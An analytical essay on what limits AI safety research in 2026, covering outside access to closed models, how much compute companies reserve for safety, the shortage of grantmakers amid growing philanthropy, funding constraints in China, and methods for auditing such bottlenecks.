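Researchers can't use an open model to determine whether a particular closed model is safe to release, or to check another company's safeguards or training process. A model's behavior depends on how its company trained it, so two models with equal benchmark scores may behave very differently when they have a chance to deceive someone. Open models also reach the same level of capability four months after the company has decided whether to release the closed one.

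The time that research takes adds to this lag. When a six-month project on the best open model ends, its results describe a level of capability that closed models reached ten months earlier. The results may still hold for newer models, but someone with access to one has to check.

Research on open models still costs money, even when the weights are free. Suppose a large open model needs 16 H100s to run. Keeping it available for a month would take about 11,700 GPU-hours, or $32,000 at the October index. A group that switches from a closed model to an open one therefore needs less permission but more chips.

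### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. One of his proposals was *embedded evaluators*, independent testers with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic said it would adopt this on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

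This could solve the problem of short testing periods. The evaluation that needs 14 days could start long before release, and evaluators could see a model during training, as Hobbhahn wants. They could also check claims that they can't test by querying a model, such as whether staff investigated a warning.

A review that METR did inside Anthropic gives some idea of how useful closer access is. METR received internal data from the company for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models, because METR's evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased ones.

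METR could not publish everything it learned. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted a lot. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, and embedded evaluators will probably face it too. McCandlish also said that METR's review was separate from the promise of embedded evaluators and had begun well before it.

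Embedded evaluators would help other researchers much less. A university group that wants a model's weights for an interpretability study gains nothing when another team is allowed to inspect the company. Embedded evaluation would also require experienced people, who are already scarce. And because the arrangement is voluntary, the company could still end it.

### The 20 percent pledge

Safety researchers inside a company don't have to ask outsiders for access to models, but they compete with colleagues for chips. Anthropic describes its compute as one pool that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. When such a company uses a GPU-hour for safety, it can't use that hour to earn revenue from customers or do capability research.

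OpenAI made the best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety research. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, to be used over the next four years. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats this pledge as a forerunner of this year's proposals.

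OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would confirm or refute this.

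Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023 and OpenAI's supply kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is 20,000, which would have been 5 percent of the total at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. (This is a rough guide, because "secured" may have included chips ordered but not yet received.) A pledge of a fixed share of each year's compute would have given safety research far more.

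Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. The share was about 12 percent in work that AI led. Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for that week, so the true share could be rather different.

Even a 6 percent share is a lot of compute. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the share-offering documents Gan cites. If about 70 percent of that went to research, safety's 6 percent would be more than $200 million a quarter, or several hundred times Epoch's grant. Moving one more percentage point of a company's research compute to safety could therefore add more than outside funders are likely to buy.

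Outsiders would have trouble enforcing such a change. Anthropic says it plans compute as a total rather than by individual workload. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so even an honest company may not know how to label it. The voluntary accord that AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes independent auditors, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety.

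### Who should give up the compute?

The think tank IFP proposes that when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, incentives should move its resources either to making such research safer or to spreading the use of AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a company that has to do more safety research should take the compute from its customers or from its capability research.

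In Gan's model, a company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. These reference shares are assumptions, though Gan compares them with Anthropic's figures. The model covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI reaches a milestone called the Automated Coder and ends when AI outperforms top experts. At the reference shares, this period lasts 18 months, during which the company's total compute doubles every six months.

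The speed of capabilities progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for it, so halving the research share slows progress to about 71 percent of its former speed. With a fixed supply of chips, the company would finish 7.5 months late, but its total compute keeps growing, so it finishes 4.1 months late.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk. Compared with the reference case, the speed of learning is

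learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

About half of what a company learns about safety comes from watching its deployed models, which needs no dedicated compute. The rest comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk accumulates with every month that a model of a given ability is in use, and some comes with each step up in ability, however long the step takes. Slowing down increases the monthly part but also gives safety knowledge more time to grow. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, after allowing for that knowledge, then

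probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for the reference case, which means that *H* is 1.39. A regulator then tries to lower the probability without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months or depriving customers of more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months.

If all the extra compute for safety research comes from the customers' share, that share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent. The value of customers' services is proportional to the square root of their share, so they lose 1 − √(35.2/45), or about 11.5 percent, of that value. The safety share rises to 14.8 percent and learning speeds up by 36 percent. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent, with no delay to capabilities.

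A better schedule lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss of services. The company puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start, then reduces this in steps, back to 5 percent by halfway through the growth in capability. Knowledge gained early reduces nearly all the risk still to come. Customers also lose less from an early cut in services, because the models are weaker then and the company has fewer chips to run them on.

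Taking the compute from capability research instead reduces the hazard by 25 percent more per unit of compute, mainly because knowledge has longer to build up. But customers get better models later. They also wait longer for the chips that capability research no longer needs once the period ends, which matters a great deal if they could use them. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point into safety when customers have 35.2 percent. Gan measures services in index units, and the regulator's whole budget is 3.61 units.

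| Source of the extra point | Cut in hazard | Services lost | Cut per unit lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers are the cheaper source in the first case, where they would have 95 percent of the compute after the period ends, but capability research is cheaper in the second, where customers would stay at 45 percent. The two sources cost the same when customers would end up with 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold.

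The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If services lose value faster as customers get more of them (a fourth root instead of a square root), it rises to 240 percent, and the compute should always come from capability research. The compute should also always come from capability research if that research starts with more than 64 percent of the total, because each point taken from it then causes less delay. (This figure is close to the funding threshold only by coincidence.) Cutting capability research is also better once the budget for customer losses passes 30.2 percent, because customers then have so little compute left that taking more would do them too much harm.

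Gan thinks Anthropic may already be past the 64 percent point. Anthropic's documents imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. If Anthropic is past that point, more safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be under 64 percent. These shares also change quickly. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025, so applying Gan's rule to OpenAI could have led to different conclusions in consecutive years.

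The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from assumed inputs and is not an estimate of actual risk. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40 percent. When he starts from 25 percent instead of 75, the same kind of schedule lowers the probability to 14 percent. Total hazard falls by about 49 percent in both cases, which describes the model's result better than a drop of 24 percentage points does. The 49 percent figure still depends on the productivity assumption. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the reference probability is 97.9 percent, and raising the safety share to 14.5 percent throughout lowers it only to 96.8 percent.

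The model also leaves out researchers, so extra compute produces extra safety knowledge whether or not anybody has time to design the experiments and interpret the results. After the three-input group adopted coding agents, it had enough GPU-hours for five projects and enough supervision for six. Nearly tripling its compute, as the move from 5 to 14.8 percent does, would provide enough for 14 projects, but the group would complete only six because it could not supervise more.

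## Money and the people who decide on grants

Extra money, like extra compute, does little without people to direct it. For more than a decade, people have argued about whether the field lacks money, capable researchers, or people who can *vet* projects (judge which ones deserve support). The answer has changed, partly because funding has grown. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026). Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, expects to commit more than $1 billion this year.

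### An old dispute

The case for talent as the bottleneck is that money can go unspent because nobody able to do the work has applied for it. EA person (2019), a pseudonymous author, offered another explanation in *EA is vetting-constrained*, which is about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of the field's money. The author argued that the movement had billions of dollars and many talented people looking for work, but that funders set too high a bar for the new organisations that could have employed them. The author proposed expanding vetting.

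In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes three rounds of recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which hires people temporarily for this work. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more good ones in 2025, many from organisations whose needs were outgrowing what the fund could give. This is one person's judgement, and his standards may have changed, but he was judging applications to the same fund each time, which makes the comparison more useful than most.

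By late 2025, the case for more funding looked strong again. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists were giving about 20 times as much to limit climate change as to AI safety. It also said that the grants Coefficient Giving recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants made with money from Good Ventures, its main backer.

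Much of that advantage came from who was giving. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising projects, and many organisations want most of their money to come from other sources. If an organisation will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Policy groups also benefit from donors who suit their politics or region. A European group, for example, is more credible with European money.

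Seven months later, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser asked for grantmakers instead. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people could find and check projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually be delayed by another year.

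These two appeals are compatible, because an organisation can need money from funders other than Coefficient while Coefficient needs more grantmakers to distribute the money it has. "Money" is too broad a term here, as "talent" was in the earlier debate.

### A billion dollars and a few dozen people

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours gives an unpublished figure of over $400 million for 2025, which may include policy work. Coefficient named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

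Its staff has grown more slowly than its spending. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, compared old staff lists and found that the number of programme staff working on global catastrophic risks, including AI, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, or about 26 to 36 percent a year. AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026.

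Hazell, who had just left Coefficient for another funder, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If the 30 to 60 direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

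Some grantmaking teams have grown much faster than the historical rate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the funder Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, while Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. Its author guesses that teams couldn't grow faster than this without losing quality, though no funder had told her so.

### What happens to money that nobody has time to judge

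Imagine a fund with $100 million to give this year and five grantmakers, each of whom can investigate 12 proposals. If every investigation leads to a grant of $1 million, then

money granted = min($100 million, 5 × 12 × $1 million) = $60 million

The other $40 million stays in the bank. A new donation would only add to it, while a sixth grantmaker would get another $12 million to researchers.

The fund could also spend all its money without hiring anyone, because a large grant to a familiar organisation may take no longer to approve than a small one to a stranger. If it used two of the 60 investigations to give $21 million each to two large organisations it already knew, the 58 smaller grants would bring the total to exactly $100 million. The bottleneck would then move to those two organisations, which could turn the extra $40 million into research only as fast as they could hire and supervise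 people.

Alternatively, the grantmakers could spend less time on each proposal and make 100 grants. If hurried grants achieve 80 percent as much per dollar as careful ones, the fund gets the value of $80 million in careful grants, compared with $60 million if it takes more care. But taking more care also leaves $40 million to grant next year. If a dollar granted next year is worth 70 percent of a dollar granted now, that adds $28 million, and the careful approach comes out ahead at $88 million. This assumes the grantmakers will have spare time next year. If the fund's income has grown faster than its staff, the $40 million will go unspent again.

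At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly worth funding get rejected or sit in a queue, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Mowshowitz worked many more hours than SFF required but still could not investigate every promising application seriously, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

Rules of thumb are especially risky for a funder who sees a proposal late. By then, other funders have usually supported the obvious choices, and the remaining proposals include both good projects they missed and bad ones they had reason to reject. Telling them apart takes time. *How to turn money into AI safety?* suggests that thorough vetting might mean talking with the applicant at length every day for a week instead of holding a single one-hour interview, or spending four days on whether a plan is feasible. The essay also suggests that for small grants it may be cheaper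 to lower the standard and accept more failures, as long as the funder can keep out frauds.

Too little money can distort research, just as too much can. According to one commenter on that essay, rejected applicants start to guess what funders like and consider changing their plans to match.

### Are grantmakers really so scarce?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes recommended grants for SFF, challenged Muehlhauser in the comments on his post. Alexander named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary recommenders spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works, and whether SFF should exist if it doesn't.

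Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to look again, or it may be waiting in the queue. Both result from limited staff time. The organisation may also be looking for other donors, or its next million may do some good without meeting Coefficient's standard. More staff wouldn't help in those two cases. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded nearly all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

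Muehlhauser also said his new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and *active grantmaking*. An active grantmaker identifies something the field lacks, outlines an organisation that could provide it and recruits a founder. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient had closed a call for proposals to make room for it. Coefficient is therefore short of grantmakers partly because it has chosen this kind of grantmaking. That may well be the right choice, but a funder that mostly answered applications could give out the same amount of money with fewer people.

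Another commenter tried to test the claim with a rough count. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 are grantmakers, there are 28 people for each grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten. That doesn't seem like a heavy workload, especially since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio should include people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. This is a fair point, since the aim is to grow the field, but nobody knows how many such people there are. It is also unclear whether a talented person would do more good as a grantmaker or by joining one of the organisations that need staff.

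Muehlhauser's $30 million figure overstates the case for grantmaking. If that money would otherwise be spent a year later, a new grantmaker contributes only the value of spending it sooner. If money spent a year later is worth 70 percent as much, as in the example, that contribution is equivalent to $9 million. This is still far more than a salary, so the case holds as long as the additional grants are nearly as good as the rest.

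Many applicants doubt that the shortage of grantmakers is real, because they keep hearing that the field needs them and then get rejected. One commenter accused employers of playing status games. Hazell instead argues that funders are slow to hire, and slow to give new staff independence, because mistakes can have serious consequences and a grantmaker's judgement is hard to check quickly. A researcher's work is easier, since a manager can check it before anyone relies on it. He adds that Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

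The shortage is worse at senior level. Muehlhauser says people straight out of university can do well as general grantmakers, as several of his hires did. But Coefficient can hire only so many of them before it needs more managers, much as research groups run out of supervisors. Hiring senior safety researchers would take them away from work that also needs them. A governance grantmaker quoted in the 2026 review, who had also started young, said experienced outsiders do not always do well in the job, so it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn.

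Most of the people making this case have an interest in it. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the review relies heavily on posts by Coefficient's staff. Coefficient's behaviour is better evidence. It has closed a call for proposals and extended an application deadline because too few people had applied, and it routinely hires fewer people than it planned to in its hiring rounds. The shortage seems real, although Coefficient could perhaps fill more jobs by lowering its standards.

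### Faster and larger grants

Coefficient has responded by shortening its investigations, removing steps that caused delays, and requiring only one person besides the investigating grantmaker to approve a typical grant. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. The grant will help set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

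That case was exceptional. Evaluations at Coefficient regularly take months, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026). Quick approval is also much easier when the applicant has a Fields Medal. Unknown applicants still have to wait while someone checks their references and reads their earlier work, so faster approvals could increase the advantage of well-known people.

With fewer people reading each proposal, more mistakes will get through. If each reader independently spots half of all bad proposals, two readers together miss one in four and three miss one in eight. In practice a third reader probably helps less than this, because colleagues tend to share assumptions and often rely on the same write-up. Using fewer readers also saves time, which allows more grants. But the worst grants can do harm as well as waste money. 80,000 Hours spoke to grantmakers who regretted funding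 advocacy that provoked a political backlash, or weak research that discredited a promising approach.

Grants have also become larger. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these come to about $298 million, equal to nearly 30 percent of the billion dollars it expects to commit this year, although the recipients will spend the money over several years.

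Large grants save grantmakers' time and let good organisations plan, pay higher salaries and buy compute. But they also make grantmakers' errors more serious. Recipients depend on a funder that probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, and if its views are wrong, few others have enough money to compensate. Coefficient has acknowledged that it was slow to recognise that progress in AI was making technical safety work more valuable.

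The third change is more active founding of organisations. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious safety projects, particularly staff of the leading AI companies. This could reach founders who would never have applied. However, grantmakers tend to search among people they know, and they may judge a project less critically when it was their own idea. The second approver therefore matters more for these grants than for ordinary applications. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had worked on starting new organisations, thought that founding one yourself was usually more effective than persuading others to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on.

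Another commenter had the impression that AI safety funders in general were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. This could be a sensible response to having a lot of money and little time. Funders could test whether it is by having a second person fully investigate a random sample of the quick approvals and recording how often that person disagrees with the original decision.

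### The money that may be coming

Coefficient is also hurrying because it expects other donors to arrive. Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (KSL, 2026). The table shows the main sources of possible donations linked to the company.

| Source | Size | What could change it |
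| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion at the offering price | Share price; the pledge is voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5 percent of the company's shares | About $75 billion at the offering valuation | Share price |
| Gifts of shares by employees, which the company matches | Unknown | Share price; most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |

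According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares could become $4 million. The totals can change quickly. In October, before the offering, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at about 30 percent less than its November figure. A fall in the share price could reduce the pledge's value just as fast.

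Forecasts of annual giving are even less certain. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes, from global health to animal welfare, once both companies are public. Nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. At 5 percent of the lower figure, the field would get $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. At 1 percent, it would get $370 million, which would be useful but wouldn't transform the field. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives had ever managed to give away all their money.

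Coefficient doesn't know how much will arrive either, but it argues that organisations should grow before it does. Hiring and planning take time, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Suppose a group of 20 people can grow by 50 percent a year without losing quality, and each person costs $300,000 a year. If it starts now, it will have 45 people in two years and be able to use $13.5 million a year. If it waits for the new donors, it will still have 20 people when they arrive, and no donation could give it two years of experience in hiring and managing. Economists would say it had too little *absorptive capacity*, the ability to turn more money into more useful work.

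If a group grows from 20 to 45 staff in anticipation of donations that don't come, it will still have 45 salaries to pay. Some of the new staff will also need supervision, which the field has too few senior people to provide. Early growth makes most sense where existing funders would support the larger group anyway, or where the group can grow without many more senior people. A smaller step would be to train grantmakers now, since every additional donor will need advice.

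Lack of variety is a problem as well as size. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht worries that new donors interested in American AI policy will find only a handful of advocacy organisations, most of which favour similar tactics. The donors could give these organisations more money than they can use well and provoke a backlash, or they could hold back. Leicht wants people to build a wider range of organisations first. He has his own reasons for wanting alternatives, since he disagrees with the leading groups about a recent bill, but a donor who dislikes every existing option would have little to fund.

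*What's wrong with grantmaking?* claims that no philanthropic field this young, with so little capacity to absorb money, has ever successfully handled such a large influx. Most of the money hasn't arrived yet, so this is a reason to prepare rather than a description of what has happened.

### China, where money is short

In China, hiring more grantmakers would achieve little, because independent safety organisations have almost no donations to compete for. The newsletter ChinaTalk argued in October 2026 that the main bottleneck there is material rather than ideological. The writer met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but there were very few jobs.

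China has many rich people, but it gives much less to charity than the United States, even relative to its billionaires' wealth. China has 539 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion, while the United States has 989 worth $8.4 trillion, about four times as much. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, about 27 times the roughly $21 billion that Chinese charities received.

ChinaTalk attributes much of the difference to regulation. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors mostly support causes the state already approves of, such as health and education. Companies provide 77 percent of donations in China, whereas individuals provide 67 percent in the United States. Corruption scandals have also made people in China reluctant to give.

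Foreign donors can't easily make up for this. The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee both arrangements. One researcher found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting that much domestically. An American funder with $10 million and an excellent grantmaker might still have no permitted way to support an independent group in Beijing. Permission is the bottleneck here, as it is for access to a company's unreleased models, and more funding can't remove it.

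In China, the state does much of the AI safety work. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. But it also develops AI models, so safety competes with its other aims. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes began in February 2025 as a network of people already employed elsewhere, without its own budget or staff. According to ChinaTalk, some of the state's work is very important, but it leaves little room for a young researcher to spend years on an idea that officials don't yet care about.

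ChinaTalk estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year and expects it to pass $1 billion by 2027. Coefficient's commitments for 2026 suggest that the total has already passed that mark, so the funding gap with China is probably wider than ChinaTalk's estimate implies.

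## How to audit bottlenecks repeatedly

A funder can't rely for long on what it learns about its grantees' shortages. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programmes for newcomers to AI safety, argued in April that generalists had replaced researchers as the field's biggest talent gap. Within months, MATS had launched a track for founders and fieldbuilders, other organisations had piloted new programmes, and many people had begun moving from research into generalist work. Over about the same period, Kairos shortened its estimate of how long its most promising participants take to start having an impact from 1–3 years to 5–9 months.

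A *bottleneck audit* is a repeated, documented check of which input limits research. An auditor can use four kinds of evidence, which fail in different ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys and interviews | What people think limits them, including projects they never started | How much more they would produce with more of it |
| Indicators, such as time to fill a post | Changes from one quarter to the next, at low cost | Why the number changed |
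| Maps of the field | What work exists and roughly how many people do it | Whether more money or staff would help |
| Direct tests | What happened when a group got more of one input | Much about other kinds of group, or about next year |

### Asking people

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people who were coming. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The published summary also reports broad agreement among attendees that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety.

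The organisers drew this claim from memos that attendees had written and shared, not from a survey question. Most attendees may well have agreed with it. But the summary omits how many memos made or disputed the claim and what kind of talent the attendees meant, so nobody will be able to check next year whether opinion has changed.

The survey asked attendees whether several risks should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of people who didn't expect AI to be able to automate most jobs until after 2032. Respondents also chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significant extra resources. They chose advocacy, governance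 and corporate advocacy most often. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent.

None of this identifies a bottleneck, because a respondent can want more money for advocacy without having a view on whether advocacy groups lack staff, money or contacts. The small averages may also be noise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on an average from 59 people would be about ±0.26, even if those people were a random sample of the field's leaders.

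The people polled weren't a random sample. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, recommended memos in which prominent members of that group promoted AI-enabled takeover as a priority, polled the attendees, and then presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The critic also found the question about resources confusing, because some respondents may have assumed a fixed total, where more for one risk means less for another, while others may have assumed a growing total.

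An organiser replied that a focus on existential risk was fair for such an event. The organiser added that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the data on this was incomplete. This is a reasonable answer about prompting, but it does less to answer the complaint about selection. Another commenter named five schools of thought that the event might have missed, and an attendee thought that about two and a half of them were decently represented.

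How respondents are selected matters less in a repeated audit if the same people answer the same questions each time. A panel that always overrates the talent shortage can still show that the shortage is getting worse. Answers collected at an annual event can't show this reliably if the guest list changes.

Even honest answers from the right people need interpreting. Carlin, Schaffer and Seabright (2007), in *Where Are the Real Bottlenecks?*, used managers' answers from more than 20,000 firms in 60 countries. They treated a complaint about telecoms, for example, as a measure of how much the problem cost the firm, which depends on the firm as well as on how bad the telecoms are. Similarly, a safety group with ten good experiments waiting will complain more about compute than a group with none, even if both have the same number of chips. If an auditor then compares complaints with output, the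 group that complains more may be more productive, and a shortage of compute will look harmless or even helpful. Carlin and colleagues warn that such comparisons measure an obstacle's importance only under very restrictive assumptions.

### Indicators and how they mislead

Development economists have a similar problem when they try to find out what holds back a country's growth. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four tests adapted from Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner. If an input is the binding constraint, its price should be high, output should rise when more of it becomes available, people should be trying to get around the shortage, and businesses that need little of it should do better than those that need a lot.

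All four tests also apply to research. For example, if supervision is scarce, groups may try to compensate by having AI systems review experiments. Such workarounds are useful evidence of a shortage because people rarely go to the trouble without a reason.

The Mexican state of Chiapas shows why one indicator isn't enough. Its workers had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker in 2010, which looks like a shortage of skills. But they earned 35.8 percent less than other Mexicans with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. Employers short of educated workers would have paid extra for them. The pay gap remained after Santos and Hani adjusted for the quality of schooling.

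Time to fill a post is the most obvious indicator of scarce talent, but hiring can be slow for other reasons. The EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under European law, has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes this largely to rigid pay scales and a process that takes several months, during which some candidates took other jobs. Having many applicants can also slow hiring. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in its *Hiring Manager* job advertisement that rising numbers of applications have left it short of capacity to vet them. An auditor should therefore record how long each stage took, what the job paid and why finalists refused. Averages should also include posts that are still open, since leaving them out omits the worst cases.

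The length of a compute queue can be a misleading measure of scarcity. If chips are free to the people using them, researchers will submit experiments that they wouldn't pay for, and the queue will be long even when the extra runs are worth little. A group that gives each researcher a strict allowance may have no queue even when compute is scarce, because everyone has learned to plan small experiments. It also helps to ask what researchers do with the results. If finished runs sit unexamined for weeks, faster chips will only add to the backlog.

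Unspent grants can mean that a group has more money than it can use, perhaps because it can't find staff, but they can also be normal early in a grant. Kairos, for example, raised $50 million for two years when it had 12 employees, so a large balance in the first few months would be expected. A more useful measure is the gap between what a group has spent and what it planned to spend by that date. A group that is on plan may still have spent the money on something it didn't much need.

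The number of applicants per mentor depends on who counts as an applicant. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 fellowship, which had about 100 mentors.

| Stage | People | Per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 22 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 8 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 1.9 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 1.3 |

The first figure is weak evidence of a severe mentor shortage, because MATS deliberately encouraged a large number of applications and then used automated scoring to narrow them down. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that about a quarter of the applicants had applied before, so adding up applicants across cohorts counts some people more than once. The best evidence of unmet demand is the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who were waitlisted instead of getting an offer. Even this number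 may be too low, because a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to rank ten.

The ratio can also rise for reasons unrelated to mentors. Applications to SPAR, a research training programme that Kairos runs, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants said that recent events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, had prompted their interest. Strong applications also increased, but more slowly.

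Prices are useful evidence of scarcity only where people can buy as much as they want at the going rate. Santos and Hani give the example of a country that caps interest rates, where loans look cheap but many businesses can't get one. Similarly, the price of donated compute or access to unreleased models may be zero even when a group badly needs more. Salaries are somewhat better evidence, particularly alongside unemployment. High pay and few good people out of work suggest a real shortage. If pay is high but many apparently qualified people are looking for jobs, either they lack the skills employers need or employers are failing to find them. If pay is low and many people are looking, there are probably too few jobs.

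### Maps of the field

Some researchers try to list all current AI safety research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in an annual series and covers the year to the end of November 2025. It sorts papers and posts into about 70 research agendas, such as lie detection and debate between AI systems. For most agendas, the review's table gives a short summary, the number of papers, an estimated number of full-time staff, the funders and some of the people involved.

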